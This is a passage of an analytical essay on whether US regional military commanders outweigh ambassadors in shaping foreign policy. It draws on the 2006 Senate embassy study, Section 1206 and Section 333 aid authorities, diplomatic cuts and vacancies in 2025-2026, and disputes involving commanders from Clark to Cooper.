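Clark commanded American forces in Europe and was also NATO's top military officer, so he answered to the allies as well as to Washington. When NATO began bombing Serbia in 1999 to stop its attacks on Kosovo's Albanians, Clark wanted to use more force than Cohen and others in the administration did. He also pressed them to prepare for a possible ground invasion.

Clark won part of the argument. The Army sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania with 6,200 troops and 26,000 tons of equipment, at a cost Priest put at half a billion dollars. But Clark never got permission to use the helicopters in combat, and the war ended without a ground invasion. O'Hanlon judged that Clark's side had largely won the debate by the end. Even so, the administration did not forgive Clark for pressing his case so publicly and, in O'Hanlon's words, he was "in effect fired".

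Clark's dispute was with his own superiors rather than an ambassador, so it shows little about whether commanders have more influence than diplomats. It does show that the Secretary of Defense could remove a commander who pushed too hard, even one who had just won a war. Later commanders may have learned from it to argue in private, where reporters are less likely to hear them.

### Were the commanders exceeding their orders?

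O'Hanlon, a defence scholar at the Brookings Institution, admired Priest's reporting more than her conclusions. He agreed that commanders had far more money, staff and freedom than most diplomats, and compared them to assistant secretaries of state stationed abroad. But he found little evidence that they regularly exceeded their powers or acted without their superiors' knowledge. Diplomatic work had become part of the job because civilians wanted it to. William Perry, Clinton's second defence secretary, and his assistant secretary Ashton Carter had pushed the military into peacekeeping and exchanges with foreign forces, including China's.

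Zinni's record mostly supports O'Hanlon. Washington sent him on his missions to Pakistan, and Cohen rebuked him over Iraq. Blair's record fits less well, because he softened a warning he was supposed to deliver and went ahead with his security communities after two departments had objected. But even Blair asked permission to visit Jakarta and delivered a tougher message when he got there.

O'Hanlon also argued that the results were more often good than bad, citing the overthrow of the Taliban and the stabilisation of Sierra Leone. This does not answer Priest's concern about accountability, because a good result does not show who chose the policy, and a commander can do good work that Congress would have wanted to know about. He argued more convincingly that some of the failures she described, such as the Bush administration's neglect of rebuilding in Afghanistan, came from civilian decisions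 rather than too much military power.

### What ambassadors and advisers have said

Some of the best witnesses are the diplomats who are supposed to have lost influence. The Center for the Study of the Presidency, a Washington research group, brought several of them together with retired officers for a series of roundtables. *Forward Strategic Empowerment* (Abshire 2001) lists ten ambassadors and three former under secretaries of state among the participants, as well as a general who had headed both European and Southern Command. The report starts from the premise that cuts had weakened the State Department while the commanders' role in foreign affairs had "grown significantly". It aimed to improve cooperation between the two sides and did not propose taking away the commanders' role. Diplomats outnumbered officers at the roundtables, which may help explain the report's emphasis on the lack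 of money for diplomacy.

Shoon Murray, a scholar of foreign policy, and Anthony Quainton, a former ambassador, asked ambassadors about their dealings with commanders. Their chapter appeared in *Mission Creep* (2014), a book on whether the military was taking over foreign policy, edited by Murray and Gordon Adams. According to Handley, a retired Army colonel who reviewed it, they concluded that, with the possible exception of Jordan, regional commanders helped ambassadors much more than they hindered them, mainly by paying for projects that the State Department could not afford.

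This is strong evidence against constant conflict, because ambassadors had good reason to complain if commanders were pushing them aside. It is less useful for judging influence, because an ambassador who depends on a commander for a new clinic may be grateful for it and still hesitate to oppose the commander's next exercise.

Murray and Quainton did find one serious problem, with Special Operations Command, which has a worldwide mission against terrorism. Its personnel often chose not to tell embassies they were coming, because the command treated almost everything it did as secret. The Foreign Service Journal (2021) gives an example from around 2010, when special operations staff at an embassy in Southeast Asia had not gone through the normal process for approving new positions, and the State Department's inspector general failed to insist that they do so. If this was typical, the biggest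 threat to an ambassador's authority came from a command that had no region and so was outside the group Priest wrote about.

Larry Butler, a former ambassador to Macedonia, puts much of the blame for the military's influence on foreign policy on the State Department, where he worked. He had been a military commander's political adviser, a post held by a senior diplomat, and later the civilian deputy to the head of European Command. In *Creeping Foreign Policy Militarization or Creeping State Department Irrelevance?*, he accepts that the commands have more money and effective control over policy in their regions. But he argues that the State Department lost influence by taking on too many causes, with more than 50 special envoys at one point, and by failing to send enough diplomats to work with the military.

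At European Command, Butler built the military's plans for each country around the embassy's own strategy and invited ambassadors to visit, but some took little interest. One important Nordic embassy found it inconvenient to join an exercise on defending the Baltic states against Russia. He also recalled a 2007 meeting where diplomats objected to compulsory postings in Iraq, and one called service there "a potential death sentence". Enough diplomats eventually volunteered, but Butler thinks no event did more than that meeting to convince the military that diplomats were unwilling partners.

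Butler's evidence for missed opportunities is better than his evidence for misplaced priorities. As an example of diplomacy distracting from security work, he describes how the American embassy in Uganda flew a rainbow flag to protest against the persecution of gay people, and an American commander training local troops had to deal with an angry Ugandan counterpart. But the embassy went ahead with its own policy and left the military to cope with the consequences, which does not suggest that diplomats had become irrelevant.

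Butler's best example of a diplomat who kept his influence alongside a military commander is Ryan Crocker, who became ambassador to Iraq in 2007, when General David Petraeus took command of the American forces there. Petraeus eventually had more than 150,000 troops, while Crocker had about 2,000 people. Crocker accepted that the military would take the lead in the fighting and used the goodwill this earned him to protect the embassy's role in other areas. When members of Petraeus's staff tried to take control of economic aid by duplicating the embassy's aid office, Crocker blocked them. He also told Petraeus politely that the embassy could do the work of a Pentagon team trying to revive Iraq's state-owned factories, and the team left the country.

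Petraeus was commanding one war at the time, not yet a region. Butler was working on Iraq policy at the State Department, so he had a stake in the story. But if Butler's account is right, a diplomat with far fewer people and far less money than the commander could still prevail on matters he cared about. The arrangement depended heavily on the two men, and their successors had a strained relationship.

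## Money, staff and vacant embassies

Petraeus had far more people in Iraq than Crocker did. Most ambassadors face a similar but smaller imbalance, which critics often cite because people and dollars can be counted.

### Budgets and staff

In 2006 the United States spent twelve dollars on its military for every dollar it spent on diplomacy and civilian foreign aid. *Embassies as Command Posts in the Anti-Terror Campaign* (2006), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff study that gave this figure, warned that the military would move into civilian work "by default". But much of the military budget pays for things like warships, fuel and soldiers' wages, which a commander can't use to win over a foreign president. The $380 million a year that Priest reported for the regional headquarters is closer to what commanders had for their own dealings abroad, although it excludes the troops and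 exercises they can offer.

Commanders also depended on the State Department for some of the military aid they handed out. The department's budget pays for Foreign Military Financing, which helps foreign armies buy American equipment, and the Defense Department carries out the programme. European Command, which covered most of Africa before Africa Command existed, complained to the Senate staff that the programme had only $6 million for its entire African region.

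Staff numbers are harder to compare. A command's headquarters is much larger than the matching State Department bureau in Washington, but most of the diplomats who deal with a region work in its embassies.

The Defense Department held a small share of the jobs in US embassies. The Foreign Service Journal (2007) reported State Department figures from November 2006 showing that diplomats held 42% of the positions at overseas posts and shared support staff held 36%. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most civilian aid, had 9%, and the Defense Department had 6%. The State Department compiled these figures to divide the cost of new embassy buildings, and they probably left out many service members on temporary duty.

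They would also have missed forces under a regional commander. Central Command had about 1,800 troops based in Djibouti, who were building clinics, wells and schools in remote parts of the Horn of Africa. Special Operations Command had provided the regional commands with about 1,000 troops for work in 50 countries. Its basic budget had grown by 81% since September 2001, to almost $8 billion.

### The Senate's study of twenty embassies

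Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, ordered its study after a briefing in June 2006. Senior State and Defense Department officials had assured him that they were coordinating well and that ambassadors were using their full authority. Lugar sent six of his staff to twenty countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East to check these assurances. They also visited the headquarters of four combatant commands and interviewed ambassadors at a conference European Command hosted that October. All six worked for the Republican majority, as The Foreign Service Journal's *Pentagon's Expanded Reach Puts Strain on Embassies* (2007) pointed out, so they had little partisan reason to embarrass a Republican administration.

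Every ambassador the committee's staff interviewed, except the one in Thailand, reported an increase in military personnel since September 2001. The committee concluded separately that military numbers were "increasing significantly" in countries without combat. The Foreign Service Journal later gave the main result as "significant increases in military personnel" at 19 of the 20 embassies, which is slightly stronger than the committee's own wording. The committee published no headcount for each embassy, so the size of a typical increase is unknown. The best indication of scale is a remark by the ambassador at one small African embassy that uniformed staff might outnumber civilians within the year.

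The increase followed from a decision by the Secretary of Defense, who told the combatant commanders after the attacks of September 2001 to plan how to find and eliminate terrorists in their regions and influence places where terrorists might recruit. The commanders sent special operations troops to train local forces and gather information. Teams of three or four people, then working in 18 countries, produced material to counter terrorist propaganda.

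Most ambassadors welcomed the extra people and money, and most seemed to know what the military was doing in their countries. But three appeared overwhelmed by the number of military staff and by the commanders' insistent requests. One ambassador had never heard of a military aid programme that the country was already receiving.

Other civilians at the embassies complained that the new arrivals rarely knew the region or its languages and often left after six months. In several countries, embassy officials thought that supervising them took more time than their work was worth. Lebanon was an exception, because military staff there had helped find safe routes for evacuating several thousand Americans during the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah.

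The committee's most worrying case was an unnamed Central African country. Its repressive government was fighting a rebellion and wanted a stronger army. The regional command called the country "a model country for security assistance", but civilians at the embassy questioned how fast the military programmes were growing. The Senate staff noticed a government soldier in American training whose backpack carried a US label, and they feared that people would blame the United States for what the army did next. The committee did not record whether the embassy or the command got its way.

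The committee recommended that ambassadors decide on every military programme in their countries. For special forces, it wanted ambassadors and regional commanders to sign agreements, or the secretaries of state and defense to sign a global one, so that ambassadors could approve, monitor and stop missions. This would have gone well beyond an ambassador's powers under the Foreign Service Act. The Defense Department was already resisting a smaller change that would have put the new military staff through the ordinary approval process for embassy positions, arguing that some of them belonged to the combatant command.

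The committee also asked Congress to give the civilian agencies at least as much money as the President requested, because lawmakers had been cutting his requests by billions of dollars. It urged senators to confirm only ambassadors with the experience to manage several agencies, and to hold them accountable for setbacks that better leadership would have avoided.

### Section 1206 and Section 333

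The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 made the Secretary of State responsible for supervising both military and civilian aid, on the view that choosing which foreign armies to train and equip is a foreign policy decision. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan weakened this arrangement. Congress let the Defense Department train and equip forces there without going through the State Department, and the Bush administration then asked for the same power worldwide. Defense officials argued that the normal budget process was too slow for urgent terrorist threats and that the State Department's budget was too small.

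Congress gave them part of what they wanted in Section 1206 of the defence authorisation act for 2006. The administration had asked for $750 million a year. Congress allowed $200 million, and only for military forces, not police. The President had to direct the Secretary of Defense to carry out the programmes, and the Secretaries of Defense and State had to "jointly formulate" them. A year later Congress raised the limit to $300 million and gave the authority directly to the Secretary of Defense.

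By December 2006 the Defense Department had committed only half of the first $200 million, which made the Senate staff doubt that the need had been so urgent. In West Africa they found officials had used the new money for items on old wish lists. The Dominican Republic was to get about $7.5 million for boats, communications and training, while only $800,000 was going to public diplomacy. The staff thought the boats would be more useful against drug smugglers than terrorists.

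Congress later made the authority permanent, and in December 2016 combined it with several similar ones in Section 333 of Title 10. Section 333 lets the Secretary of Defense train and equip foreign security forces for listed purposes, including counterterrorism and border security. The Secretary of State must concur in each programme, and the two departments must plan it together.

Concurrence lets the State Department refuse a programme, but it doesn't guarantee diplomats a say in which programmes are proposed. In several embassies in 2006, civilians saw their job as reviewing choices that "the military side of the house" had already made. They also had to hear about a programme in time to influence it, which didn't always happen. At least one embassy didn't learn that its country would receive Section 1206 aid, as part of a counterterrorism programme around the Sahara, until well after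 the President had announced it. European Command briefed the ambassador responsible for São Tomé and Príncipe a month after a similar announcement.

The embassy in Yemen had a better procedure. Its military aid office worked with the Yemeni defence ministry to identify what was needed, then took the requests to the ambassador's deputy and the political staff, and the ambassador approved what went to Washington. Elsewhere, diplomats who became involved late could still prevail, as the ambassador in the Sahara case did after objecting to the aid. In written answers to Lugar, the administration had said that if a commander thought a Section 1206 programme was urgent and the ambassador had doubts, "the ambassador's views would prevail".

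Nina Serafino of the Congressional Research Service thought that critics of the military's growing role had overlooked Congress. According to Handley's summary of her chapter in *Mission Creep*, she questioned whether the Defense Department had tried to expand its mission and argued that Congress had kept the State Department in charge of most of the new work. Congress required the State Department's concurrence in almost all the laws it passed on Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001. In 2004 it extended the requirement to all support for special operations overseas. It also moved some of the Defense Department's money to the State Department, including money for Pakistan's security forces.

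Serafino's budget figures also conflict with the usual story. From 2001 to 2010, the State Department's accounts for security assistance grew by 65% and the Defense Department's by 32%. For a group of programmes that included counterterrorism, peacekeeping and demining, State's accounts grew by 168% and Defense's by 20%. But a smaller percentage increase can be more money if the account was larger to begin with. Growth of 32% on $1 billion would add $320 million, while growth of 168% on $100 million would add $168 million. Serafino's legal argument is stronger. Congress gave the Defense Department new powers, but it usually gave the State Department a veto over their use. The Senate's study suggests that embassies differed widely in how well they could use that veto.

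### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has made heavy cuts to the civilian foreign policy agencies. USAID stopped running aid programmes on 1 July 2025, and the State Department took over those that remained. The same month, the State Department sent layoff notices to more than 1,300 of its employees. In December 2025 the administration recalled dozens of career ambassadors, more than a dozen of them from Africa, according to Semafor's *US lacks scores of ambassadors in Africa*.

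The country has also lost many of its most experienced diplomats. *Trust is Gone* (2026), a report by the diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), estimates that the Senior Foreign Service, whose members are the diplomatic equivalent of generals and admirals, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026. AFSA also surveyed its active-duty members, and 72% of respondents reported heavier workloads because of staff shortages, up from 61% a year earlier. The 1,061 respondents chose to take part, and the union is fighting the administration over bargaining rights, so the survey may overstate the unhappiness, though the estimate of senior staff losses does not depend on it.

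The end of USAID could affect the balance between embassies and the military in ways that budgets don't show. In 2006, Senate staff found that embassies with a USAID office were "far more capable" of reviewing the military's humanitarian projects than embassies without one. USAID staff knew how to judge a plan for a well or a clinic. *America's Diplomats* (The Steady State and Cekuta, 2026), an article by a group of former national security officials and a retired ambassador, reports that 37% of respondents to AFSA's survey said losing the agency had had a major impact in their country. Some embassy staff described taking on health and humanitarian work without the people or expertise to do it.

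Ambassadorial vacancies have also grown. About a fifth of ambassador-level posts were empty in November 2015, which a former Senate staffer called "rather unprecedented", according to PRI's *The problem for US diplomacy* (2015). AFSA's *Ambassador Tracker* listed 109 of 195 posts as vacant on 19 May 2026. *10 Career Diplomats Confirmed to Serve as U.S. Ambassadors* (Hense, 2026) reported that the Senate confirmed ten career diplomats at the end of September, seven of them for African countries. The day after the confirmations, AFSA counted 92 vacancies among 196 posts, according to PINA's *U.S Ambassador vacancies threaten global influence, national security* (2026). By 27 October there were 93.

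Counts by country differ from AFSA's total, partly because one ambassador can cover several countries. A State Department list from April 2026 named 117 countries without an ambassador, according to News Central TV's *34 African Nations Without US Ambassadors*. AFSA's total also includes posts at international organisations and three countries, Burma, Eritrea and Syria, with which the United States does not exchange ambassadors.

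Sorting AFSA's May list by military command shows where regional commanders were most likely to be dealing with an embassy that had no ambassador:

| Command's region | Ambassador posts | Vacant on 19 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa Command | 50 | 37 |
| Southern Command | 25 | 17 |
| Pacific Command | 29 | 16 |
| Central Command | 20 | 10 |
| European Command | 46 | 18 |

The vacant ambassadorships included those to Brazil and Colombia in Southern Command's region, and to Australia, Indonesia and South Korea in Pacific Command's. In Central Command's region, the United States had no ambassador in Egypt, Iraq, Pakistan or Saudi Arabia.

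In 2015 most vacancies arose because nominations were stuck in the Senate. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, gave the same explanation in October 2026, but it doesn't fit the May list, where only 14 of the 109 vacant posts had a nominee waiting. The President had not nominated anyone for the other 95. In 2025 he had nominated 64 political appointees and only six career diplomats as ambassadors, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Ambassador Tracker* (2026). The Senate confirmed most of them.

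### Do the numbers show who decides?

When an embassy has no ambassador, the chargé d'affaires can still refuse country clearance or object to a military programme, but may have trouble getting in to see the host country's president. AFSA's *Can't Anybody Here Play This Game?*, a column on earlier vacancies, says that ambassadors get high-level access and chargés "frequently do not". Most chargés are also the embassy's deputy head, and doing both jobs leaves them less time to study a commander's proposals.

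Vacant embassies may increase the influence of presidential envoys rather than that of the commander. Semafor reports that the administration has often used high-profile envoys to negotiate its major deals in Africa, including a peace agreement between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In those cases power has moved from the embassy to people close to the President, so a commander who wants to change the policy has to persuade them too.

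General Laura Richardson, who headed Southern Command from 2021 to 2024, has publicly called for the empty posts to be filled. She and Liz Schrayer, who heads a coalition that lobbies for diplomacy and aid, made the case in the Washington Examiner in *Iran chaos proves solving ambassador shortage is an urgent need* (2026). They wrote it after Iran attacked several Gulf countries, when the United States had no ambassador in the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Iraq or Saudi Arabia. They also cited Panama, which had no American ambassador from 2018 to 2022 and signed 47 agreements with China in that period. Panama had its own reasons for dealing with China, so the vacancy may not explain the agreements. But Southern Command had a four-star commander throughout, and by Richardson's account the commanders, herself included, did not make up for the missing ambassador.

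The Senate's study has the best evidence that money can bring influence. One ambassador told the staff that he was starting to become less effective with foreign officials as more resources went to special operations forces and intelligence. The officials were "following the money" when they decided which Americans to cultivate. This is one person's impression, and the committee found no sense among host governments that the military dominated American policy in their countries.

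Another ambassador, in Africa, described European Command as having a lot of money and wanting to do something with it. He said no to programmes he objected to. He had recently suspended one military official's clearance, and the official was gone the next day. Both ambassadors were dealing with a richer military, and no count of money or staff would show the difference between them. A count of vacancies also would not show what policy a government would have followed with an ambassador in place. The political scientist Matt Malis has tackled this problem by studying ambassador turnover.

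## Disputes since 2002 between commanders and civilians, and who prevailed

Five commanders since 2002 have had disputes with some record of what they wanted, who opposed them, who decided and what happened next: William Fallon, David Petraeus, Erik Kurilla and Brad Cooper, who all headed Central Command, and Alvin Holsey, who headed Southern Command. Only Petraeus had an ambassador as a main opponent, and at the time he was commanding the war in Iraq, one level below a regional commander. Most of the other disputes were with the White House, the Defense Secretary or fellow officers, so they show more about a commander's power in Washington than about his power over embassies.

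### Fallon, Iraq and Iran

Admiral William Fallon took over Central Command in March 2007. President George W. Bush was sending more troops to Iraq and pressing Iran over its nuclear programme, and Fallon had doubts about both policies.

Fallon, the regional commander, wanted American forces to leave Iraq faster because he worried about having too few for a crisis elsewhere. Petraeus, who commanded the forces in Iraq, wanted to keep the extra troops there into 2008. Fallon was Petraeus's superior, but Bush spoke to Petraeus regularly by video link and adopted his timetable in September 2007.

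Fallon told Al Jazeera that the "constant drumbeat of conflict" over Iran was unhelpful. In March 2008 Esquire published an admiring profile that presented him as the man standing between Bush and a war with Iran. Fallon resigned within days, saying that reports of a gap between his views and the President's had become a distraction. Defense Secretary Robert Gates accepted the resignation but denied that there was any significant gap.

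Fallon lost his post but got the outcome he wanted, because Bush never attacked Iran. Fallon probably did not cause that outcome. In December 2007 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped work on nuclear weapons in 2003, and Bush wrote in his memoir that this tied his hands militarily. Gates, who stayed in office, also opposed a strike.

### Petraeus, Crocker and a visit to Damascus

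In Iraq, Ambassador Ryan Crocker stopped General Petraeus's staff from taking over economic aid. In public, Petraeus called Crocker "my great diplomatic wingman". Gerald Loftus, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2007), disliked the phrase because a wingman flies slightly behind the leader. He thought it typical of a system in which diplomats increasingly worked under soldiers.

Butler's account of what happened in private suggests the opposite, at least on aid. But Loftus also argued that war zones are "military turf", where the diplomat will always come second. Crocker's success doesn't refute that, because he had conceded the fighting to Petraeus at the start, so the two men had no dispute over the most important subject in Iraq.

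Petraeus took over Central Command in October 2008, when his reputation was at its height, and proposed visiting Damascus to talk to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, whom the Bush administration was trying to isolate. ABC News reported that officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon all rejected the idea, and Petraeus did not go. Blair had also needed permission for his trip to Jakarta, but unlike Petraeus, he had the support of the Defense Department's civilians.

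### Holsey and the boat strikes

Admiral Alvin Holsey took over Southern Command in November 2024. In September 2025, American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that the administration accused of smuggling drugs, killing the people aboard. On 16 October 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Holsey would retire at the end of the year, about a year into a post that regional commanders usually hold for about three.

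The New York Times reported that Holsey had raised concerns about the strikes, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Hegseth had asked him to leave after months of friction. Holsey gave no reason when he announced his departure. The Defense Department denied that he had raised any concerns, which would mean there was no dispute. If the newspapers were right, Holsey wanted more caution, Hegseth disagreed, and Hegseth easily prevailed. The strikes continued after Holsey left, and in January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

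Whatever the reason, other commanders could see the risk of objecting. Hegseth has removed senior officers from almost all the services, including the heads of the Army and the Navy and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026).

### Kurilla and the forces for Iran

General Erik Kurilla headed Central Command from April 2022 to August 2025, under Joe Biden and then Donald Trump. He wanted to use more force against Iran and its allies, including the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen and was attacking ships in the Red Sea.

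In Biden's last year, Kurilla asked for a more aggressive campaign against the Houthis but did not get it, as Responsible Statecraft's *Is Israel's favorite US general helping to push us into war?* recounts. He tried again when Trump took office. General Charles Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested making new estimates of what an attack might achieve before giving the President any options, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Pentagon Dispute in Trump’s First War Foreshadowed Iran* (2026). Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025, and the campaign began in March.

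Kurilla's success did not last. Trump gave the campaign thirty days to show results. In that time the Houthis shot down seven Reaper drones, two American fighter jets fell off an aircraft carrier, and the operation cost more than a billion dollars. Trump then made a deal with the Houthis to end the direct fighting. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that opposes most American military interventions, was hostile to Kurilla, but the sequence of events does not depend on its opinion of him.

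Kurilla had more lasting success in getting forces sent to his region. In June 2025, when Israel and Iran were at war, Politico reported that almost all his requests had been approved. The Independent's *Meet General 'Gorilla'*, summarizing Politico's findings, cites four people who described opposition from General Dan Caine, Brown's successor as chairman, and Elbridge Colby, the department's policy chief, both of whom warned against committing too much to the Middle East. Hegseth sided with Kurilla. The department sent a second aircraft carrier and more fighter jets, although moving the ships weakened US forces in the Pacific, where the department's leaders had said they wanted to concentrate on China.

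Earlier defence secretaries sometimes refused such requests to keep forces balanced around the world. One person told Politico they had never seen Hegseth refuse Kurilla. A diplomat said Kurilla did not hesitate to ask because Hegseth "backs him again and again", according to Ynet's *'Very good at getting what he wants'*.

The Defense Department rejected this picture. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, told The Independent that Hegseth treated all his regional commanders the same way and also heard advice from the chairman and the policy chief before deciding. Another defence official said there was "absolutely no daylight" between Kurilla and Caine. Officials have an obvious reason to deny a rift during a war. But if this official was telling the truth, Kurilla's record is less impressive than Politico made it look, because he had no objections from the chairman to overcome and Hegseth approved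 what his senior officers agreed on.

Bilal Saab, who worked at the Pentagon in Trump's first term, thought the approvals had "little to do with Kurilla himself". He believed nobody at the Pentagon or the National Security Council was resisting the transfer of forces to protect American troops. On this account, any general in Kurilla's post would have got the ships, because the troops within range of Iran's missiles were in Central Command's region. One of Politico's unnamed sources similarly complained that Central Command "always" tries to grab forces from everyone else.

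Other officials gave Kurilla more credit. Dan Shapiro, who had run Middle East policy at the Pentagon until that January, said he was unusually persuasive and had been under Biden as well. A former official thought Hegseth was easily won over by officers who seemed tough, as Kurilla did. Kurilla was also about to retire, so he had less to lose by pressing his case.

### Kurilla and the decision to bomb

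Hegseth decided to send ships to the region, but only Trump could decide to attack Iran. In the spring of 2025 Kurilla and Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, discussed how the United States might support an Israeli attack if Trump approved one. Trump chose to negotiate, but Israel attacked on 13 June. Colby, Vice President JD Vance and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had advised Trump to concentrate on diplomacy, according to Responsible Statecraft. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump then pushed Israel and Iran into a ceasefire.

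The American Conservative, citing The Washington Post, reports that Kurilla was one of Trump's chief military advisers and that the President preferred his advice to Hegseth's. But The Jerusalem Post reported in February 2026 that Caine had been Trump's dominant adviser on Iran since the June war, and that officials who wanted to influence the President had deliberately approached Caine. Both could be partly right, if Kurilla was most successful at persuading Hegseth about forces and Caine had more influence with Trump on how to use them. The newspapers also relied on different sources, and an official who talked mainly to Caine would probably think Caine mattered most.

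Dan Caldwell, a former adviser to Hegseth, suspected that supporters of a war were hurrying to start it before Kurilla retired. Caldwell had opposed the war, and Hegseth's office had let him go that April. The timing fits his suspicion. But if the policy had depended on Kurilla, it should have weakened when he left, and in February 2026, six months after his retirement, Trump began a much larger war with Iran.

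### Cooper, his successor

Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's deputy, succeeded him in August 2025. The President, the Defense Secretary, the chairman and the main enemy all stayed the same, so comparing the two men is the best available way to judge how much depends on the person in the post.

Cooper has been less forward with the President. The Jerusalem Post's *CENTCOM chief Brad Cooper's ups and downs in shaping Trump's war* reports that he usually gives his broader views to Caine, and sometimes to Hegseth or Secretary of State Marco Rubio. He regards this as the proper role for a regional commander and believes his concerns reach the people who matter. He met Trump with Hegseth and Caine aboard Air Force One in July 2026, and met him again at the White House on 29 October. Ynet's *Trump receives rare Iran strike briefing as US weighs renewed war* (2026) calls such meetings rare.

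Cooper planned Operation Epic Fury, the campaign that opened the war on 28 February 2026. By July the fighting had narrowed to the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, where Iran had been stopping oil tankers. After two weeks of American bombing around the strait, Cooper recommended stopping because, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing*, the strikes had badly damaged Iran's ability to attack ships and few of the chosen targets were left. Trump paused the strikes on Friday 24 July.

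Cooper may have persuaded Trump that the limited bombing was useless without being the one who talked him out of a bigger war. Two people who knew Cooper's position told Axios that it had affected the decision. Cooper saw no point in more bombing of the same kind, but he suggested a return to full-scale operations as a possible next step, to hit the 20% of targets that Epic Fury had missed. Trump had been leaning towards that earlier in the week, and the arguments against it came mostly from other people. Caine warned that the United States was short of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles, and he and Vance both raised concerns about escalation at the Friday meeting, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026). Iran and Oman were also negotiating over the strait.

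By October Cooper's command wanted to resume major strikes. A source told Ravid and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Trump, Netanyahu's dilemma*, that Hegseth and the leaders of Central Command were the strongest supporters, while most of Trump's advisers preferred sanctions and other pressure. Trump wavered, then ruled out an attack before the midterm elections on 3 November. Cooper presented updated options at the White House meeting on 29 October, but Al-Monitor could not establish whether Trump had decided anything (*CENTCOM chief briefs Trump on Iran strike options*, 2026). In early December Trump was still counting on economic pressure to end the war.

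That month Cooper asked his staff for several theories of what the White House might accept as a victory and what each would take, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Confused Over Trump’s Iran Strategy* (2026). Cooper was hardly dictating policy, since he had to guess the aim of his own war. But if his staff's guesses become the options that Trump chooses from, Cooper will have helped to set that aim.

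Central Command kept getting forces under Cooper, as it had under Kurilla. In August 2026 Hegseth ordered some troops in the Middle East to stay through September and others into 2027. *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026), a Washington Post report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that the heads of European, Pacific and Southern Command and the Navy's top admiral formally disagreed but complied. Admiral Samuel Paparo of Pacific Command objected to giving up a carrier group and destroyers. The Navy's top admiral told Hegseth that barely a quarter of its destroyers were ready to deploy. The Pentagon disputed the report (NOTUS, *Pentagon Pushes Back on Report of Military Concerns About Iran*). Cooper's own requests were not made public.

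### Who spoke to foreign leaders

Cooper has had plenty of access abroad. He met Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus in September 2025. Israeli officials told Axios, and The Jerusalem Post's *US CENTCOM chief hosts military meeting with Israel, Arab nations* recounts, that a year later he gathered the military chiefs of Israel and seven Arab countries in Germany and assured them that American forces would not withdraw under Iranian attack. Critics worry about this kind of policy promise, but it matched what Trump was doing at the time, since he was keeping more than 50,000 troops in the region on alert.

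In November 2026 Cooper spent a week in the Middle East and held talks with civilian and military leaders in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to Central Command. *Глава ВС США обсудил военное взаимодействие с союзниками на Ближнем Востоке* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarises the command's announcement without naming the civilians. Commands have good reason to publicise such meetings, and an announcement that the two sides discussed security does not show whether anyone changed his mind.

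On several of these trips, Cooper accompanied someone else or carried out a task for the White House. He went to Cairo with Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and Steve Witkoff, another presidential envoy, to help conclude the ceasefire in Gaza. He also joined the two envoys for the first round of talks with Iran in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post reports that he was there to frighten the Iranians. The White House also sent him to Syria and Iraq when fighting threatened to free dangerous prisoners.

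Trump and his circle handled the main political business. In September Trump himself talked to the rulers of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and to leaders from at least six other countries. Vance contacted a senior Iranian hardliner to try to restart negotiations, according to earlier Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Ynet. Raufoglu's *US Keeps Military Option Alive As Iran Talks Near A Critical Test* describes Vance's public warnings about what would follow if diplomacy failed. Waltz, by then ambassador to the United Nations, explained the July pause on television.

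Ambassadors to countries in the region hardly appear in these accounts, and in several of those countries the post was empty. Most of the influence that ambassadors lost seems to have gone to the President's envoys and the Vice President, so comparing Cooper with the local ambassador would overstate his influence.

### The results side by side

| Commander and issue | What he wanted | Who disagreed | Who decided | What happened |
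|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallon, Iraq, 2007 | A faster withdrawal | Petraeus | Bush | Bush chose Petraeus's timetable |
| Fallon, Iran, 2007–08 | No war, and less talk of one | Officially nobody | Bush | No war; Fallon resigned |
| Petraeus, aid in Iraq, from 2007 | His staff wanted control of economic aid | Crocker | Crocker and Petraeus | The embassy kept control |
| Petraeus, Syria, 2008 | A visit to Assad | White House, State and Defense Departments | Bush administration | No visit |
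| Holsey, boat strikes, 2025 | More caution, by press accounts the department denies | Hegseth | Hegseth | Strikes continued; Holsey retired early |
| Kurilla, Houthis, 2024 | A harder campaign | Biden administration | Biden | Refused |
| Kurilla, Houthis, 2025 | The same | Brown and others | Trump | Approved, then ended within weeks |
| Kurilla, forces, 2025 | More ships, aircraft and air defences | Caine and Colby, by press accounts the department denies | Hegseth | Almost all approved |
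| Kurilla, Iran, 2025 | Readiness to join an Israeli attack | Vance, Colby and Gabbard | Trump | Talks in spring, bombing in June, then a ceasefire |
| Cooper, Hormuz, July 2026 | A halt, or a return to full-scale strikes | No known opponent of a halt | Trump | Trump paused the bombing |
| Cooper, forces, August 2026 | Not on record | Three regional commanders and the Navy's chief | Hegseth | Forces stayed at Central Command |
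| Cooper, Iran, October 2026 | New major strikes | Most of Trump's advisers | Trump | No strikes before the midterms |

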